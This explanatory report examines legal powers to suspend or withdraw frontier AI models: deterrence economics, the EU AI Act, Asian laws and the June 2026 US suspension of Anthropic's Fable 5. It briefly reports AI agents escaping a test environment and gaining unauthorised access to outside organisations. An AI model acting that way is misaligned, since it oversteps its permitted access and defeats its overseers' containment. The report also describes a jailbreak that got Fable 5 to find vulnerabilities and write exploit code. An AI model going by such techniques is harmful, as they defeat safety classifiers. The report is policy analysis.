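# Legal powers to suspend or withdraw deployed frontier AI systems, and whether they deter developer misconduct

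## What a stop order is and how the threat of one could deter

A stop order is a binding order by a public authority to suspend, restrict, withdraw or shut down an AI system. Regulators have long held similar powers over aircraft, railways and chemical plants. These powers are new for AI, and the debate over them mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which a few companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them) train at very high cost. Membership of this class changes as models improve. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a near-equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so a model can drop out of the class when better ones arrive.

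An authority may want to stop a model that is doing harm. It may also want developers to know that it could stop theirs, in the hope that they will take more care. Whether the threat has this effect is the harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### What an order can reach

How easily a model can be stopped depends largely on where its weights are stored. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over an API (the channel through which one program calls another). Stopping such a model is technically simple because the developer can cut off access. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from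 two of its models, the company pulled both for everyone within hours.

Other developers publish their weights for download. Copies then run on machines the developer does not control, so an order addressed to the developer can end official downloads and updates but do little else. Even when the developer hosts the model, an order may not stop all of its activity if the model works as an agent, taking actions through other companies' software. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

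Lawyers distinguish three measures. A suspension temporarily halts access or operation. A withdrawal takes a model off the market. A recall also applies to copies already supplied. Under the AI Act, it covers any measure to have a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because customers have no copy to return. For published weights they differ greatly, because a download page is easy to take down but disabling every copy is close to impossible.

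### Standing and borrowed powers

A standing power is one that legislators write into law in advance. The law names an authority and sets a procedure and a trigger, which is the finding or event that must come before an order. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes one such power in the EU AI Act. The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Act lets it fine a provider that ignores the request. The trigger for a withdrawal is loose, because the text requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". Before asking for risk-reducing measures, by contrast, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.

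A borrowed power is one that legislators created for another purpose and that officials then use against an AI system. The June 2026 order, for example, relied on export-control law, which governs goods and technology going to foreigners. The United States had little else to use. Perez reports that no American legal instrument written for AI gives officials the power to halt a system in operation, though a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act has been before Congress since July 2026.

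Perez dislikes the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a piece of engineering. Perez says a working stop has four parts: what it is technically possible to interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. A good standing power settles the legal parts before an emergency, while a borrowed power tends to leave them to be disputed during one. This matters for deterrence because a developer can avoid triggering a stop only if it knows roughly what would trigger one.

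### Deterrence and containment

Deterrence prevents misconduct through fear of the consequences, while containment prevents further harm by stopping the system, and works just as well if the developer was never afraid. Economists and criminologists call containment incapacitation, and their usual example is prison. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, also gives the example of a business losing its right to operate in a market.

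*A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) shows that imprisonment can be worthwhile as containment even when it deters nobody. People in the model live for two periods and may commit one crime in each. Say a crime gains them 10 and a period in prison costs them 20. If the chance of punishment is 0.5 or higher, the threat can deter everyone. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it can deter only the young, who have two periods to lose. Below 0.2 it deters nobody. Even then, if each crime does harm of 100 and prison costs the state 5 per period, it is worth locking up the young offenders who are caught. Two periods of prison cost the state and the offender 50 in total, and prevent a crime whose harm exceeds its gain by 90. A stop power could likewise be worthwhile for containment alone, so a stop order that ended some harm is not, by itself, evidence that the power deters.

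A stop order can also deter different firms, either the developer it stops or rivals that see it happen. This roughly matches the distinction Nagin draws in *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological research, between specific deterrence, the effect of having been punished, and general deterrence, the effect of threatened punishment. One can occur without the other. Nagin reads the prison studies as showing that imprisonment either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. A stopped developer may also have to fix the fault to get its model back, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and a fix made under that condition is weak evidence of how the firm will behave next time. Rivals' behavior is better evidence of deterrence because nobody has ordered them to do anything.

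### Misconduct and honest accidents

Misconduct here means a developer's avoidable breach of duty, such as releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised or concealing an incident. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe corporate crime similarly, as violations of criminal, civil or regulatory law by companies or their officials, mainly for the company's benefit. Both involve a choice, but misconduct is slightly broader because a developer can break a commitment without breaking a statute.

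The threat of a stop order cannot deter an honest accident. Suppose a developer ran the tests it should have run and disclosed what it found, and the model still failed in a way no one had foreseen. An authority may have good reasons to stop that model, but the developer made no decision that the threat could have changed. In practice, accidents can be hard to tell from misconduct, because a developer may choose to skimp on tests and the resulting failure can look like bad luck.

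An authority could stop a frontier model because a safeguard is missing, or wait until there is an incident. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar choice with a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can punish the firm for the tank or wait and punish it for a spill, and in principle either approach deters. Punishing the firm for the tank takes a smaller penalty, because the expected harm is smaller than the harm of an actual spill. The smaller penalty is an advantage when the firm could never pay for a spill. Punishing it for the spill spares officials from estimating how dangerous the tank was. An authority that waits for incidents will find them easier to prove than missing safeguards, but it will also penalise developers who did nothing wrong.

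### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard model goes back to an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of it, sets aside theories of criminal character and assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

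p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function. For someone who cares only about the average result in money, this shrinks to Y − p × f. The offender weighs a gain against a punishment multiplied by its probability.

For stop orders it helps to split the probability in two. Nagin observes that the certainty of punishment is really a product of several chances (of getting caught, of conviction once caught, and so on), and that there is no reason to expect each of them to deter equally. So let b be what a developer gains by misconduct, p the chance that the authority detects it, q the chance that the authority then acts, and S the cost of the stop to the developer in lost revenue and lost customers. The developer refrains when

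b < p × q × S

and the right-hand side is the expected sanction.

In a hypothetical case, a developer stands to gain $200 million by releasing a model early, without the safeguards it promised. It estimates a 0.3 chance of detection, a 0.5 chance that the authority would act on what it found, and a cost of $1 billion if the model is stopped. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $150 million, so the developer goes ahead. If it instead believes the chance that the authority would act is 0.8, the expected sanction rises to $240 million and it holds back, even though the penalty and the chance of detection are unchanged. The threshold is two-thirds, where the expected sanction equals the $200 million gain.

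The q in the formula is the developer's own estimate. Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on perceived probabilities, whatever the true ones are. The threat is credible to the extent that the developer believes the authority would use its power. When customers depend on a model, a stop tends to cost the developer more, but the authority also tends to be more reluctant to order one.

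In theory, the authority could get the same result by leaving q at one-half and raising S above $1.33 billion. Becker noted that severe punishments look cheaper than more police, but Nagin concludes from the evidence on crime that the certainty of getting caught deters far better than the severity of the punishment. One study Nagin finds convincing found no detectable drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and began to face adult penalties. By contrast, in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well. These findings are about individuals, and a company with a legal department may calculate the risks better. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a very large S can make up for a small p or q.

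A large S can also lower q. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and an official deciding whether to switch off a widely used model faces the same reluctance. In Becker's analysis, a fine causes society little net loss because somebody receives the money. Imprisonment also harms people other than the offender, and a stop order is closer to imprisonment in this respect because the developer's customers lose too.

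If every breach leads to the same total shutdown, a developer that has already committed a small breach has no reason to avoid a large one. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, is to reserve heavier sanctions for worse acts. This is an argument for a power with several levels, from restricting one feature to full withdrawal.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Reputation is the easiest of the omitted factors to add. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does so for India's data-protection law by adding a reputational loss to the fine. With a fine of 250 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), a reputational loss of 100 crore and a 15 per cent chance of incurring both, the expected cost of a breach is 52.5 crore, compared with 10 crore a year for complying. For stop orders, it also matters when the reputational damage occurs. In the invented case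 with q at one-half, the expected loss was $50 million too small to deter the developer. If its reputation suffers only when the authority issues an order, the damage would have to exceed $333 million to deter it, but if its reputation suffers as soon as the misconduct comes to light, $167 million is enough. Nagin describes a similar effect among individuals, whom an arrest can harm whatever the court later decides.

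The model also assumes that a company acts as a single decision-maker. In practice, S falls on the firm, while b may go to a manager with a launch date to meet. Polinsky and Shavell expect a firm that faces the right penalty to monitor its staff accordingly. *Battle for our Souls*, a 2023 law-review article, gives reasons to doubt this. It treats employees' perception of the law as largely a product of the organisation, where time pressure, targets and a failure to discipline wrongdoers can all distort it.

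A developer's convictions can make the threat of a stop order unnecessary or ineffective. Some developers would keep their promises without any threat, because they think it right or because their colleagues would despise them otherwise. Others sincerely believe that a rule is mistaken or that their safeguards are good enough. These developers don't see themselves as committing misconduct, so they never weigh its benefits against the risk of a stop order.

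Error does the most damage to the formula. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence just as wrongful acquittal does, because it narrows the gap between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Suppose the authority examines well-behaved developers as often as it detects misbehaving ones, and stops a well-behaved one with probability e. Good behaviour now carries an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

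b < p × (q − e) × S

In the earlier case where the threat worked, q was 0.8. If e is 0.2, the benefit of good behaviour falls from $240 million to $180 million, and the developer goes ahead with the misconduct. An authority that acts readily but carelessly can therefore deter less than one that acts seldom but accurately. Mistakes also push cautious firms to take excessive precautions or abandon the activity altogether.

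### Three positions

Supporters of a standing power hold that developers behave better when they believe an authority can stop them, mainly because the threat makes them take earlier, milder measures more seriously. Others value stop orders for containment but expect little deterrence from them because, in Perez's view, failures in complex systems are normal events that a threat cannot eliminate. Critics of official discretion see the power itself as a danger because, without clear standards, officials can use it against a company they dislike. Rozenshtein raised this concern about the "standardless" letter of June 2026.

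## Powers already in force in Europe and Asia

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the clearest standing power over general-purpose models. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of these models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 mostly have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. China, South Korea and Vietnam also let officials halt AI, but their laws apply to services or systems, not the underlying models.

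### From a question to a withdrawal

Every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) must publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. If the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks", such as people losing control of it, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

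The mildest way to check compliance with these duties is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. For these evaluations, the Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to its *Article 92* page.

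Under the European Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators are doing. These powers raise p, the chance of detection in the deterrence formula, and a threat to withdraw a model would deter little without them.

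The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before any of these steps, but it doesn't have to. The dialogue matters most when the model may be withdrawn. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk can then offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings. A threat of withdrawal could have its whole effect during the dialogue, by prompting these commitments, without the Commission ever using the power.

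The Commission's last step, under Article 93, is to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets a loose condition for making this request and doesn't require the Commission to try milder measures first or to find that the developer broke the law. Perez reads the request as binding once made, despite its name.

### If the developer refuses

The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether a developer gives misleading information, denies access for an evaluation or refuses to withdraw a model. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement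 was, so any marginal deterrence depends on how it sets fines below the maximum.

The procedure is slow. The Commission first sends its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. If a fine follows, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. To challenge the withdrawal itself before any fine, a developer would have to use the general right under the EU treaties to ask the EU courts to annul a binding act, and doing so doesn't normally suspend the act. Delay is unlikely to protect a developer from a fine, because the Commission has five years to impose one and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

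Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101, the Commission cannot itself cut off access to a model. A developer that would lose more by withdrawing a model than by paying the fine might therefore refuse and pay, at least once. The fine thus roughly caps S, the cost of the stop to the developer. This cap would not exist if officials could block access directly.

The July 2026 procedural rules let the Commission act faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement. This power is tied more closely to misconduct than Article 93 is, because it requires at least an apparent breach. It may also be easier to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 mention no such order and a developer could argue that procedural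 rules are the wrong place to create one.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. In these dialogues, which began before enforcement did, the AI Office assesses compliance and helps developers with unclear points. Most of the relevant developers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments under the Act. The AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

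Staffing could be another reason. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit for models with systemic risk was small and that few independent evaluators were qualified to test frontier models. A Pour Demain report recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the office was reluctant to confront them. In the formula, that would lower their estimate of q, the chance that the authority acts on what it finds.

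The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

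Some of the safety requests followed incidents that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to OpenAI after one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wrote to Anthropic after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In both cases, the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This fits the stated policy of escalating when cooperation falls short.

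etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), drawing on the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission has said publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that it was building secure environments to test them itself. A spokesman also said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to the same report. By early December 2026, though, the Commission appears to have only requested information. It is not known to have evaluated a model, requested a withdrawal or imposed a fine.

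Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's presence on the market, so they are poorly suited to problems that arise in a developer's own tests.

### National authorities

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built on one. National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints, police many of these systems, and Perez sets out their powers:

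- **Article 79:** If a system breaks the Act and presents a risk, the authority orders its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority must ban or restrict the system, or withdraw or recall it, itself. Under Article 81, every other member state must take restrictive measures too once the EU-level procedure finds the national measure justified.
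- **Article 82:** If a high-risk system (one used in a sensitive area such as hiring or education) complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the operator to remove the danger.
- **Article 83:** If formal faults such as missing documentation persist, the authority can restrict or ban a high-risk system or have it recalled or withdrawn.

Article 82 is purely a containment power. It applies when the operator has followed the rules, so there is no misconduct to deter. Article 83, by contrast, works as a deterrent because it punishes a breach that the developer can easily avoid, even if the breach harmed nobody.

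High-risk systems must also have a "stop" button or similar control for the person overseeing them, but no public authority can press it. The company using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think following the instructions could create a risk. Perez also points out that the provider writes those instructions, and the company has no independent way to find risks the instructions miss.

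National powers matter less for frontier developers than they seem to. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for systems embedded in certain regulated products, to August 2028. It also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026. The AI Office therefore oversees OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority oversees a recruitment tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but it did so under privacy law.

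A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to look into it, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A frontier developer's estimate of q therefore depends heavily on how willing this one office is to act.

### Promises to withdraw

Developers can also stop their own models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, "as necessary".

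The signatory itself decides whether the trigger has been met, and it would lose revenue if it decided so. The clause still has some force, because the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, and internal records showing that a company judged a risk unacceptable and kept selling the model would be strong evidence of misconduct. But a company can avoid creating such records by never concluding that a risk is unacceptable.

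Developers' own safety policies are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. For major decisions such as pausing development, most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

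These scores depend partly on the reviewers' judgment, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy could score poorly. Better promises are possible, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Vague wording is also a problem for regulators, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do something "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

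Perez read more recent versions of several policies and found hardly anything about withdrawing a model once people are using it. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of the three scenarios about competitors. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model before release. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft's general AI standard includes discontinuing a system that proves unfit for its purpose, but only as one of several options.

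OpenAI's promise was nearly tested in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether being unable to rule out the Critical level counts as reaching it, which a more precise policy would have specified beforehand.

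### China, Korea and Vietnam

The Asian laws differ most in what has to happen before officials can act.

| Provision | Who can order a stop | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), Article 21 | Regulators responsible under several existing laws | A violation, if the company refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious | The service |
| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026), Article 30 | Cybersecurity and other departments | The same | The service |
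| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The technology in operation, or the service |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026), Article 40 | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of the Act | The violation, which can mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force March 2026), Article 12 | The competent state agencies | A serious incident, where a stop is necessary | The system |

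China's rules, which Perez describes as built for information control, set escalating penalties where no other law specifies one. Regulators start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline, and they suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Suspension is therefore unlikely for an ordinary first violation, and the threat of it mainly deters companies from ignoring correction orders.

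The 2026 measures cover AI services that interact with people in a human-like way. They add a milder sanction, under which officials can require a company to suspend new user registrations. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when the violation harms someone's life or health, so for a large company almost all the deterrent effect must come from the possible loss of the service. A company that discovers a major security threat must itself limit functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records.

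Korea's two laws on stop orders serve different purposes. The older one lets an agency head request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The request doesn't depend on wrongdoing, so this is a power to contain harm. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no body is dedicated to it.

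The newer law targets misconduct. It requires companies to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, monitor for safety accidents, and assign people to oversee high-impact systems. The minister can order a company to end a breach of these duties, and a company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. Companies therefore know what conduct to avoid, but the order is poorly suited to emergencies because it comes only after an investigation.

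Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national instruments in how it divides responsibility for stopping AI. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 or 18 months to comply, but officials can request their suspension if they find a risk of serious harm, even before any incident.

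Vietnam's power, like any triggered by incidents, can be used against a careful developer that was unlucky. How far it rewards good conduct will depend on how officials apply "when necessary".

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez compared forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and corporate policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, the two Chinese measures, the two Korean acts, the Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act.

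A provision counts if it lets someone order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. An order to end a violation counts if obeying it could mean taking the service down. Korea's newer law qualifies on this basis. Suspending a single user's account does not count, because the service keeps running for everyone else. Removing an app from a store does not count either.

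The rule for inclusion is broad enough to cover California's act, although only the other six on the list let an official order a halt. California's act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the developer's system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content. The customer must then stop using the system, and government lawyers can sue to enforce this. The developer's system keeps running elsewhere.

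The total of forty, on the other hand, makes stop powers look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the instruments are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a duty to stop. Counting them as one entry would give seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those let officials halt a system. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle.

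With either adjustment, Article 93 of the EU AI Act is still the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. Perez also found that no instrument fully specifies when a stopped system may start again. A developer estimating the cost of a stop therefore has to guess whether it would last days or months.

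## The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use, and Fable 5 stayed off for nineteen days. Rozenshtein notes that officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Much of the public evidence comes from the two parties to the dispute or from unnamed officials, so several important facts are still in doubt.

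### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

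Officials had seen Fable 5 before the order to suspend it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. People close to the matter said that agencies inside the Commerce Department, which issued the order, had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

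Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic first. On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials, though he reportedly raised worries about frontier models in general. Officials also had tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day before the order, but he did not persuade them. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (2026), relaying Politico, names the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, among the participants.

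Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, wherever that person was. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

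The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running. Lutnick's order was based on nationality because export-control law exists to control what foreigners receive. An order restricting particular countries or customers might have spared most users.

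### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. He described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another unnamed official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

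By Anthropic's account, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities the model found were minor and already known. Later in June, the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

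If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, because they could have used other models. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could check. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The government has published no technical evidence in reply.

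Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its first statement, only in its post of 30 June. Officials may also have worried less about what Amazon had found than about what else the same jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic says the jailbreak unlocked only requests within a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities.

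The government has also given more than one reason for the order. Sacks cited a jailbreak and a refusal. In the letter itself, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. One report said a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) warns that this claim rests on a single source and adds that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

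In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials find unacceptable, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the evaluation.

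It is hard to find misconduct in this case. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, and no American law required it to prevent them all or to withdraw a model on request. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks, so Friday's demand to fix the flaw or pull the model was in effect a demand to pull it. According to Sacks, Anthropic's refusal prompted the order.

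### The legal basis, step by step

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which includes intangible information. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a French engineer in California reads controlled designs, for instance, the employer has exported them to France.

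Agencies usually publish new rules and invite comments. BIS can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was the first to cover every foreigner in the world. The public learned its wording only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

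Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. For the order to be lawful, three things have to be true:

1. An AI model is an item that the regulations cover.
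2. Letting someone use it remotely counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. The licence requirement can extend to all foreign nationals.

The first is arguable. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the law firm Mayer Brown observes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick did not identify one. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit the definition best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some of a model's answers might also qualify, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. Lutnick's order, however, restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular kind of answer.

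The doubts about remote use are more serious. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This strongly suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

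The government's best reply is that access gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This has some force, since Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model a release of its technology.

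On the third condition, the military-intelligence provision applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule on these grounds. The interim-controls provision has no list of countries and may be a stronger legal basis for the order.

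Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The later analyses, written with access to the letter, are more sceptical. An Anthropic customer made several of the same arguments in federal court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

### Other powers officials could borrow

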